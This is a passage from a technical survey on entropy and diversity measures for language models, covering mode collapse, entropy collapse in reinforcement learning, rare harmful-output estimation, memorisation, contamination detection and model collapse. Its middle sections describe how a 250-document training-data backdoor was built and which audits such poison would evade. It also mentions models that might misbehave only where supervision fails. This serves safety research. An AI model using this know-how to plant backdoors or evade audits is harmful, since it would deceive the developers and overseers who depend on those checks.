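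Variety of wording stayed stable or rose over the same training. On a story-writing task, the length-adjusted distinct-n score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think, while the mean distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Think's stories became more alike while their wording became more varied, so a monitor that counted n-grams would have shown a large gain in diversity.

Part of the loss in diversity came from removing errors. For six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured diversity among all answers and then among only the correct ones. Suppose training lowers diversity from 0.30 to 0.12 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones. The drops are 0.18 and 0.10, so 56% of the loss (0.10/0.18) counts as real narrowing and the rest as removed errors.

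| Task | Share of the loss that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics, three sets | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The figure for HumanEval may be too low, because embeddings of program text can miss differences in structure. The researchers compared the structure of correct programs and found an average distance of 0.53 for Think on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base model on MBPP. Because the benchmarks differ, the two figures aren't directly comparable.

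The paper also tests whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. Suppressing the reasoning in Think models did not restore diversity on most tasks, and the paper concludes that the collapse is in the model's weights. Its detailed results contradict this for summaries. On one summarisation task, suppressing reasoning doubled the mean distance from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Summary quality also dropped sharply, so some of the regained variety probably came from worse answers.

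Think's steepest losses were on PRISM (78%), which includes contested questions, and TruthfulQA (79%). Distances between embeddings can't show which viewpoints disappeared. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. This could reflect several points of view or mere inconsistency, and the paper's results can't distinguish the two.

### Repetition within and across models

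Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied mode collapse using 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot users. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from every model, at a temperature of 1. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

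These similarities have no proper baseline. Randomly paired answers had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but they came from different prompts, and two descriptions of the same phone case will resemble each other even if both are original. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs only indicate the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence in September 2026. According to Parikh, they found that 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers already exceeded the similarity threshold, although some excess similarity remained.

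Parikh's census avoids the threshold by asking for single words and counting exact matches. It grew from 44 models at its start in July 2026 to 105 by October. Each of the 105 models answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of all answers about trees, and "apple" 83% of those about fruit. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. "Oak" was just as dominant when models could answer freely, so the one-word format didn't create the pattern.

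People's answers were less concentrated than the models' in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's. "Orange" was 14% of people's first answers for a fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers. The comparison is imperfect because the people were US students from around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only each student's first example.

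Pooling all answers mixes repetition within a model with similarity between models. To separate the two, Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer in each of 14 categories. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Even when models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. For condiments, 91% of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard".

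The census also includes checkpoints from open training pipelines. Parikh scored each one by the average surprise of its answers under the pooled answers of all 105 models. For a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo, the average fell from 5.88 bits for the base model to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, and then only to 2.15 by the end of training. This agrees with the results for Think, but not with Liu's finding that preference optimisation was responsible. Some of the first drop came from the model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh compared the probabilities of the most popular answers directly, the base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, versus 17% by chance.

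This kind of collapse isn't inevitable. DeepSeek's V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, and V3.2, which DeepSeek made by further training the same base, scored 3.23. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, V3-0324 scored 1.48 bits and V3.2 scored 2.03, so most of the increase came from wider sampling.

### Models that are too varied

Skobelev and colleagues compared four small models with human data and found that the models could be either more or less varied than people. They had the models answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Before any fine-tuning on survey data, three models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth model's ratio was close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured the similarity of program structures, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers,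 and both Gemma models were less varied.

The programming result is weaker evidence of excess variety than it appears, because the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Wrong programs can differ in many ways, so the Qwen models' correct solutions might be less varied than people's.

Supervised fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the median ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below. In the surveys, all four models were within 10% of human diversity after roughly 3,000 examples. But small amounts of data could move the ratio further from 1. For the model that started closest to human diversity, it rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back towards 1.

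Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's match probability differs from the target's by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model. If the divergence is 0.01 nats and people's answers match 30% of the time, the model's must match between 20% and 40% of the time. At a divergence of 0.5 nats, the bound is 0.71, which rules out very little. This guarantee about diversity is therefore useful only when a model already predicts people's answers well.

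### Why a higher temperature is a poor remedy

Banayeeanzade and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match the set of acceptable continuations. They describe two failures. In the first, some unacceptable tokens rank above acceptable ones, so no cutoff can separate the two. In the second, a few acceptable tokens receive most of the probability, even if the ranking is correct.

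The second failure explains why raising the temperature often produces nonsense before it produces variety. Suppose one acceptable token has a probability of 0.9, nine others have 0.01 each, and 10,000 unacceptable ones share the remaining 0.01 equally. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. The combined probability of the unacceptable tokens then rises from 1% to 84% because there are so many of them.

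Tests on US states separate the two failures. A cutoff that kept exactly as many top-ranked tokens as there were acceptable ones gave Llama-3.1-8B perfect validity and diversity, so the ranking was right and only the probabilities were too uneven. For random digits, the same cutoff did not immediately give high diversity. The losses compound over a long answer. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that near-perfect validity limits diversity to about half at each step where the model has a real choice, or about a thousandth after ten such steps.

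An experiment on open-ended prompts supports the idea that good alternatives exist but rarely appear. The researchers used a language model to label acceptable tokens for the first two steps of an answer and sampled only from those. Embedding-based diversity was 0.40 with this method, compared with 0.33 for the best standard cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. The margins of error were 0.11 to 0.15, so the improvement over the best cutoff is uncertain.

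This account is compatible with over-diverse models, because a model can give too much probability to its tail as well as too little. It also gives monitors a reason to report validity and diversity together. Otherwise, an operator could clear a low-diversity alarm by raising the temperature, even if that made the answers worse.

### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model a policy, and policy entropy is usually its token entropy during training. It often falls steeply, and the training objective explains why. Developers commonly maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best possible policy then gives each answer y the probability

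π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose two stories are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.05, the better story becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. A small difference in reward is enough for collapse, even if training works exactly as designed.

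Equal rewards don't fully protect variety either. Suppose a model uses one correct method 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, with equal rewards for both, and gives a wrong answer the other 40% of the time. Simple reward maximisation without a penalty strengthens each correct method in proportion to how often the model already uses it. By the time accuracy has risen from 60% to 96%, the rarer method's share of correct answers has fallen from 17% to about 6%, and the effective number of correct methods has fallen from 1.57 to 1.24.

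Cui and co-workers fitted a formula to this trade-off in 2025, using training runs without any measures to preserve entropy:

R = −a e^H + b

R is performance on the task, H is the policy entropy in nats, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. e^H is an effective number of next tokens, and performance rises linearly as that number falls. That number can't go below 1, so performance can't exceed b − a. With a = 0.4 and b = 1, a model with an entropy of 0.5 nats scores 0.34 and can reach at most 0.6.

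The formula describes particular training methods and isn't a general law. Setting the temperature to zero brings entropy to zero, but it doesn't raise an untrained model's performance to the predicted ceiling. ProRL's developers took steps to keep entropy from collapsing, and in the measurements by Wu and colleagues in the previous section, the model became more accurate while its token entropy rose. A model can therefore improve without losing token entropy.

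Ordinary quality scores don't reveal a collapse in either case. Evaluators usually score each answer separately and take the average, so sixteen copies of one excellent story score as well as sixteen different excellent stories. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) makes this argument about training dashboards, where reward rises and individual answers look good throughout a collapse. It cites a case reported by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. The paper offers no new experiment on mode collapse, but the Olmo results show the same effect. On the story-writing task, a language model judge preferred Think and Instruct to the base model more than 97% of the time, although their Vendi Scores had fallen by 63%.

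Scoring several answers to each problem as a set can reveal differences that average accuracy misses. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%, but with 16 attempts per problem, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. Think also gained less than the base model from taking the majority answer of 16 attempts on GSM8K (0.4 percentage points versus 24), partly because its accuracy was already 93%. On geometry and algebra problems, however, models with similar accuracy gained more from majority voting when their correct answers were more varied.

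## Why rare harmful material barely moves entropy

Mode collapse affects most of a model's answers, so a diversity measure has a good chance of detecting it. A poisoned document or a dangerous answer may be one in a million, and only its content makes it harmful. Entropy is badly suited to finding such cases because it doesn't depend on what the outcomes are, and outcomes with a small share of the probability can change it only slightly.

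### Equal entropy, different danger

Suppose a user asks two models how to make a nerve agent. One always refuses and the other always gives working instructions, but each uses one of four wordings, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both have an entropy of 1.28 nats, because the formula contains only the probabilities. The proof in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation* (2019) relies on the general property that permuting the outcomes never changes Shannon entropy.

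Changing the order of the Hill number or taking a larger sample therefore can't separate the two models. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help either. One model always refuses and the other always complies, so the semantic entropy is zero for both.

The argument applies to any summary statistic that ignores which probability belongs to which answer. A comparison with a trusted baseline, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can avoid this limitation, but it could trigger the same alarm for a model that only reworded all its refusals as for one that had started to give harmful instructions.

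### How far a small share can move entropy

If someone replaces a share d of a distribution over k outcomes, the entropy changes by at most

d ln(k − 1) + h(d), where h(d) = d ln(1/d) + (1 − d) ln(1/(1 − d))

The second term, the binary entropy, is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability d. *Round Complexity of Common Randomness Generation* (2019) states the bound in this form, and *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) calls it the Fannes–Audenaert bound. The bound holds for any d up to 1 − 1/k.

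To see why, suppose we describe the new data to someone who already has the old data. Saying whether each item changed takes h(d) nats on average. For each changed item, we also have to say which of the other k − 1 outcomes replaced it, which takes at most ln(k − 1) nats. The new entropy can't exceed the old entropy plus this extra information, averaged over all items. Swapping the old and new data gives the same limit on how far entropy can fall.

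*Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* (2012) points out that no such limit exists when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, because even a tiny share can spread over any number of new outcomes. A corpus contains a finite number of items, so the limit applies.

### The 250-document study

An attacker may need to poison only a tiny share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce gibberish.

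Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They found a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

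The study is limited because a model that produces gibberish on cue is more of a nuisance than a danger. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, though in a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The study does not establish whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for much larger models.

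The reported share of training tokens is easy to check. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the share 0.00016%. (The recipe itself suggests only about 800 tokens per document. The higher average may come from counting with a different tokenizer, and the lower one would halve the share.)

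With d = 0.0000016 and 100,000 token types, the two terms of the bound are 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the entropy of the corpus's token frequencies moves by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats. Counting phrases instead of tokens would raise this limit only to about 7 × 10⁻⁵ nats, even with a trillion possible phrases. An attacker would have to replace at least about 0.6% of the corpus, or 1.5 billion tokens, to move its token entropy by 0.1 nats.

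Estimation errors are far larger than the poison's effect on entropy. A plug-in estimate from ten million random tokens has a bias of about 0.005 nats, more than 100 times the largest possible effect. The 30-kilobyte streaming sketch has an error of up to 0.1 nats, and reducing that to 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats would take more than 100 gigabytes.

An auditor can avoid both problems by counting every token, but would then need to know what the entropy should have been. When new material makes up a small fraction d of the tokens, the entropy changes by roughly d times the gap between the material's average surprise, under the corpus's token frequencies, and the corpus's entropy. If the tokens of fiction are half a nat more surprising than average, replacing one ordinary document in 10,000 with fiction of the same length raises the entropy by 5 × 10⁻⁵ nats. That is more than the poison could change it,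 and web crawls vary by much more than one document in 10,000. If 250 documents were also enough to poison a corpus of ten trillion tokens, which is untested, their largest effect on the entropy would fall to about 10⁻⁶ nats.

### Looking at smaller pieces

An auditor can measure entropy over smaller parts of the corpus instead of averaging over all of it. A poisoned document is a negligible share of the corpus but nearly all of its own window, and its several hundred random tokens look nothing like ordinary prose. The auditor could also measure each website separately. If all 250 poisoned documents are on one site and make up 20% of its text, the bound allows that site's entropy to change by up to 2.8 nats. If the attacker spreads them over 250 sites, so that they make up 0.1% of the text on each, the limit is 0.02 nats per site.

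Local tests raise many more false alarms, but here a false alarm can do little harm. If the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 260,000 harmless documents. The developer could delete them all, although many would probably be unusual but legitimate text, such as tables or rare languages. The filter can also miss some of the planted documents. Since the attack failed with 100 documents in the experiments, removing 60% of the 250 might have been enough. If an attacker planted 1,000, the filter would have to remove 90%.

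How well local measures work depends on the form of the poison. Souly and colleagues gave each poisoned document its own opening and its own gibberish, so any two share almost nothing except the trigger, and near-duplicate detection would miss them. Souly and colleagues did not test filters, so the table below is inferred from how the measures work.

| Poison | Duplicate clusters | Entropy per window | Entropy per source |
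|---|---|---|---|
| One text, copied many times | visible | usually invisible | visible if a few sites hold the copies |
| Gibberish, different each time | invisible | visible | visible if a few sites hold it |
| Fluent text, different each time | invisible | invisible | probably invisible |

The bottom row matters most. The fine-tuning attack used readable questions and answers, and an attacker could vary their wording, length and host. Even a perfect search for harmful text might not be enough. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and co-workers in which a model learned responses to secret prompts that never appeared in its training data.

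### What a clean test says about the answers

The continuity bound also applies to a model's answers. If one answer in 10,000 becomes harmful and there are 1,000 possible kinds of answer, the entropy changes by at most 0.0017 nats. Entropy estimates from ten samples are typically wrong by about half a nat, so a tester who can recognise harmful answers does better by counting them than by estimating entropy.

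Suppose none of n answers is harmful. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is therefore about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Ten clean answers rule out only rates above 26% (the exact bound), and after 10,000 clean answers the rate could still be as high as 0.03%.

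*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries to get a first approximation of the expected number of failures, assuming independence. At a million queries a day, a rate of 0.03% means 300 harmful answers daily. Lowering the upper bound to one a day would take three million harmless test answers. The bound also assumes that the test prompts resemble those of real users, so it doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test.

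Testing one answer to a request can give a very different result from testing many. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. For each request, they compared the answer a model gives when it always picks the likeliest token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | At least one in 10,000 |
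|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the language model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would, through its errors alone, find a "harmful" answer for 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least for Olmo's answers, but the paper acknowledges that such judges can make mistakes.

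Unlike the rule of three, an estimate of missing mass doesn't require a definition of harm, so it covers behaviours that nobody thought to look for. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 answers into kinds and finds 50 kinds that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate then gives unseen kinds a total probability of 5%, so about one in the next 20 answers should be of a new kind. But the estimate uses only counts, so the relabelling argument applies again. The missing 5% could be new ways of declining politely, or behaviour that would have stopped the developer from releasing the model.

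### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling draws rare answers more often, then weights them to correct for the oversampling. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes the model less likely to refuse. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each occurrence then gets a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples will contain the answer, and 250 × 0.0002/500 recovers the original probability of 0.0001.

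The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't validate the smallest estimates. The method also needs the model's weights.

Small changes in a prompt's wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, that probability was about one in a million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" but 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases. Even a very accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be little help in predicting the probability for a paraphrase.

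*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare prompts instead of rare answers. Low-probability estimation, the problem it addresses, means estimating how often a random prompt leads to a particular token when the model always picks its top-scoring token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with 4.3 billion runs, but gave each estimation method only 65,536.

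Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token, while activation extrapolation doesn't need to find any. The better version of extrapolation splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because finding an input that produces the token can be infeasible. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, the probability of each output is predictable, but nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output.

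The experiments used toy conditions, with models of one to four layers, prompts of independently drawn tokens, and single-token outputs. The ranking is also less reliable than it looks, because many importance sampling estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that can handle zeros. They added a method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. If one in ten of the remaining activations passes each of eight successive thresholds, the overall probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. This method was best or tied for best when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates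 much more, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety tester might prefer.

Other follow-ups from 2026 move closer to realistic use:

- *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains a slightly altered copy of the model to produce the event, and tests it on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2.
- *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) needs no altered copy. It samples from the original model and shifts its budget towards promising partial answers.
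- *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) avoids sampling altogether, but only for simple networks with random, untrained weights.

UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* still lists low-probability estimation as an open problem. It gives a reason besides scale, which is that a system trying to subvert supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision would fail.

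### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may also want to know how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test:

1. For each test prompt, compute the probability p that the model produces the harmful behaviour. This is informative even if the behaviour never occurs in the test.
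2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

A straight line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time prompts become ten times rarer. If it is 16 for the worst prompt in 100 (a probability of about one in nine million) and 8 for the worst in 1,000 (one in 3,000), the forecast is 4 for the worst in 10,000 (2%) and 2 for the worst in 100,000 (14%). A test of 1,000 prompts would look reassuring, even though a deployment 100 times larger would contain a prompt that works about one time in seven.

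Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method. If the 72% and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests and used prompts from the same distribution.

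Angell and colleagues also report good forecasts of this general kind, using their own estimates of p. However, they split a pool of paraphrases at random, so nearly every "unseen" request closely resembled one in the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the forecast of Jones and colleagues did less well. The prompts were toxic ones from real users, the behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. They explain that such errors can occur when a test misses a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and no forecaster can account for the dangerous ones if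 scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about them.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast is accurate. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the fine-tuning cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The risk is that a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

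## Training-data diversity as a safety signal

A few hundred poisoned documents can corrupt a model without visibly changing the entropy of its corpus. Even when an auditor measures a change in diversity, it isn't obvious what that change predicts about the trained model. The evidence differs for memorisation, leaked test questions, training on model-written text, and the spread of harmful behaviour.

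### Memorisation

A model that can recite its training text may reveal private or copyrighted material. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Memorization Law*, tested whether models memorise low-entropy text more easily. They used two OLMo models with public training data and sampled 240,000 passages for the smaller one (1 billion parameters) and 300,000 for the larger (7 billion). For each passage, they did the following:

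1. Give the model 100 tokens of the passage and let it write the next 50.
2. Count the single-token edits needed to turn the model's text into the real continuation. Zero edits means perfect recall.
3. Compute the plug-in entropy of the 50 real tokens.

For single passages from the smaller model's corpus, entropy and the number of edits correlated at 0.581, so entropy accounted for only about a third of the variation (0.581² = 0.34). Huang and colleagues then pooled all passages with the same number of edits and computed one entropy for each pool, which left about 50 data points. The correlation rose to 0.972 for the smaller model and 0.945 for the larger.

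Pooling passages averages out the scatter that makes single passages hard to predict. In the same way, average income can correlate almost perfectly with years of schooling even though people with the same schooling earn very different amounts.

Pooled entropy is also on a different scale from the entropy of a single passage. A 50-token passage has an entropy of at most log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, while the line fitted to the smaller model's pools runs from 7.1 bits at zero edits to 11.2 bits at 50 edits. An auditor therefore can't insert one document's entropy into the formula.

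Differences in pool size may explain part of the trend. The plug-in estimate of entropy is too low for small pools, and the larger model's perfectly recalled continuations contained only a few dozen distinct tokens, so that pool was either very small or very repetitive. When Huang and colleagues divided each pool's entropy by the maximum for its number of distinct tokens, the trend reversed, with a correlation of −0.816. The original trend therefore comes from the growing number of distinct tokens, which larger pools would also produce.

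Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict memorisation of single passages. Their result supports the claim that models tend to recall low-entropy text more often on average, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a model has memorised a particular password. Counting duplicates is a more useful check, because duplication is a better-documented cause of memorisation and copying a document a hundred times doesn't change the entropy of its text.

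The paper also uses the fitted line to infer whether a model trained on a whole dataset. The inference was correct in all four cases in the main test, but the model had trained on the dataset in only one of them. For the larger OLMo model, the slope was 0.142 on its own training data and 0.155 on newer text, so the margin may be small.

### Leaked test questions

Benchmark scores mean little if the model's training data included the test questions. *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes detecting such leaks from the model's answers, which should be unusually alike for questions it has memorised. The detector generates one answer at a temperature of zero and then samples more at a higher temperature. A sample counts as a near-copy if it is within a few token edits of the first answer, with a limit of five for answers of 100 tokens. The detector flags the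 question if more than 1% of the samples are near-copies, so one in 50 is enough.

Dong and colleagues argue that chance matches are very unlikely. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.95 will repeat a particular 100-token answer only about 0.6% of the time. But at 0.99 per token, it will repeat the answer about 37% of the time. A model whose outputs have collapsed could therefore be flagged on questions it has never seen.

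In the original test of 2,224 cases, the detector had an AUROC of 0.761 for code and 0.846 for reasoning problems, compared with 0.571 and 0.699 for the best rival methods. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, got much worse results with smaller models, of 70 to 410 million parameters. He added test questions to the fine-tuning data one, five or ten times and compared the detector with perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, which is low for text that a model predicts well. The table shows how often each method classified questions correctly after full fine-tuning of the largest model on school mathematics, where guessing would be right half the time.

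| Copies of each leaked question | Similarity of answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 51% | 100% |
| 10 | 96% | 100% |

Across nine combinations of dataset and training method, the detector's accuracy was 50–53% when each question leaked only once. Sela chose the detector's threshold on the test data, which should have inflated its accuracy. The detector failed because a model can learn from a question without settling on one answer. Larger models memorise more easily, so the detector may work better on them, but varied answers are not good evidence that a benchmark is clean. Perplexity did better than the detector in every condition where either method beat chance, although it requires access to token probabilities.

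Reinforcement learning causes the opposite problem, because it makes answers more alike even for questions outside the training set. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) leaked questions during reinforcement learning and found that Dong and colleagues' detector had average AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50 on two 7-billion-parameter models. Perplexity had average AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.53.

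Their own method asks the model for a solution, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. It records the token entropy at every step of both answers and compares the two sequences. If the sequences are very similar, the model probably couldn't leave a path that training had rewarded. The method raised the average AUROCs to 0.70 and 0.64. Two of the four question sets each contained only 15 leaked and 15 clean problems, so each AUROC on those sets has a standard error of about 0.1. *LaRA* (2026) also treats entropy and likelihood as unreliable after reinforcement learning, and uses the model's internal activations to detect leaks instead.

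### How rare content disappears

As model-written text spreads across the web, developers may train new models on the output of older ones. Researchers call the resulting degradation model collapse. It usually develops over several generations of models, unlike mode collapse, which is one model's lack of variety relative to a reference. Definitions of model collapse vary, and *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) found at least eight in 28 papers.

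*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) explains how sampling alone can cause model collapse. Suppose the fruit-naming chatbot says "apple" with probability 0.7 and "fig", "mango" and "plum" with probability 0.1 each. A second chatbot learns the exact frequencies in ten of the first one's answers, a third learns from ten of the second one's answers, and so on. The chance that "plum" is missing from the first ten answers is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If it is missing, the second chatbot gives it a probability of zero, and no later chatbot can say it. Eventually only one fruit is left, and there is a 70% chance that it is "apple".

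With M samples per generation, the chance that two answers differ falls on average by 1/M of its current value each generation. For the chatbot, it falls from 0.48 to 0.17 after ten generations. With a million documents per generation, it would fall by only a millionth each generation, but a topic that makes up one document in a million would still have a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation. Rare content can therefore disappear long before the order-2 diversity measure changes noticeably.

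Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text from the previous one. Later generations performed worse on real text, but keeping a random 10% of the original data in each generation limited the damage. Later models wrote more text that the original model considered highly probable, along with some that it would almost never have produced. The first change lowers the text's average surprise under the original model and the second raises it, so the average could hide both. The experiment may also exaggerate the loss of variety, because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for probable continuations instead of sampling at random.

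### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing the old. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. Each generation of models produced a new dataset as large as the original. Cross-entropy on real stories rose when the new dataset replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

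When the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only model-written text, performance still declined, though more slowly, so the amount of data wasn't the whole explanation. For a simple regression model, Dohmatob and co-workers had shown that error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the argument to accumulating data, where the i-th generation adds error in proportion to only 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded.

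Rare content can disappear even when the error is bounded. In a test on face images, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

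### Does falling entropy give early warning?

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) proposed using entropy to detect model collapse earlier than ordinary tests do. He repeatedly trained small models on their own stories and measured the entropy of their predictions on a fixed set of examples. The main alarm went off when entropy fell below half its starting value. He counted a collapse as visible once perplexity on real text rose above five times its previous best and stayed there. The alarm came before visible collapse in all five runs, at a median of generation 4 for the alarm and generation 6 for the collapse.

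Zhang's results for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) are less encouraging. He trained one series only on model-written text and another on model-written text mixed with 10% real text.

| Generation | Entropy, no real text | Perplexity, no real text | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
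| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

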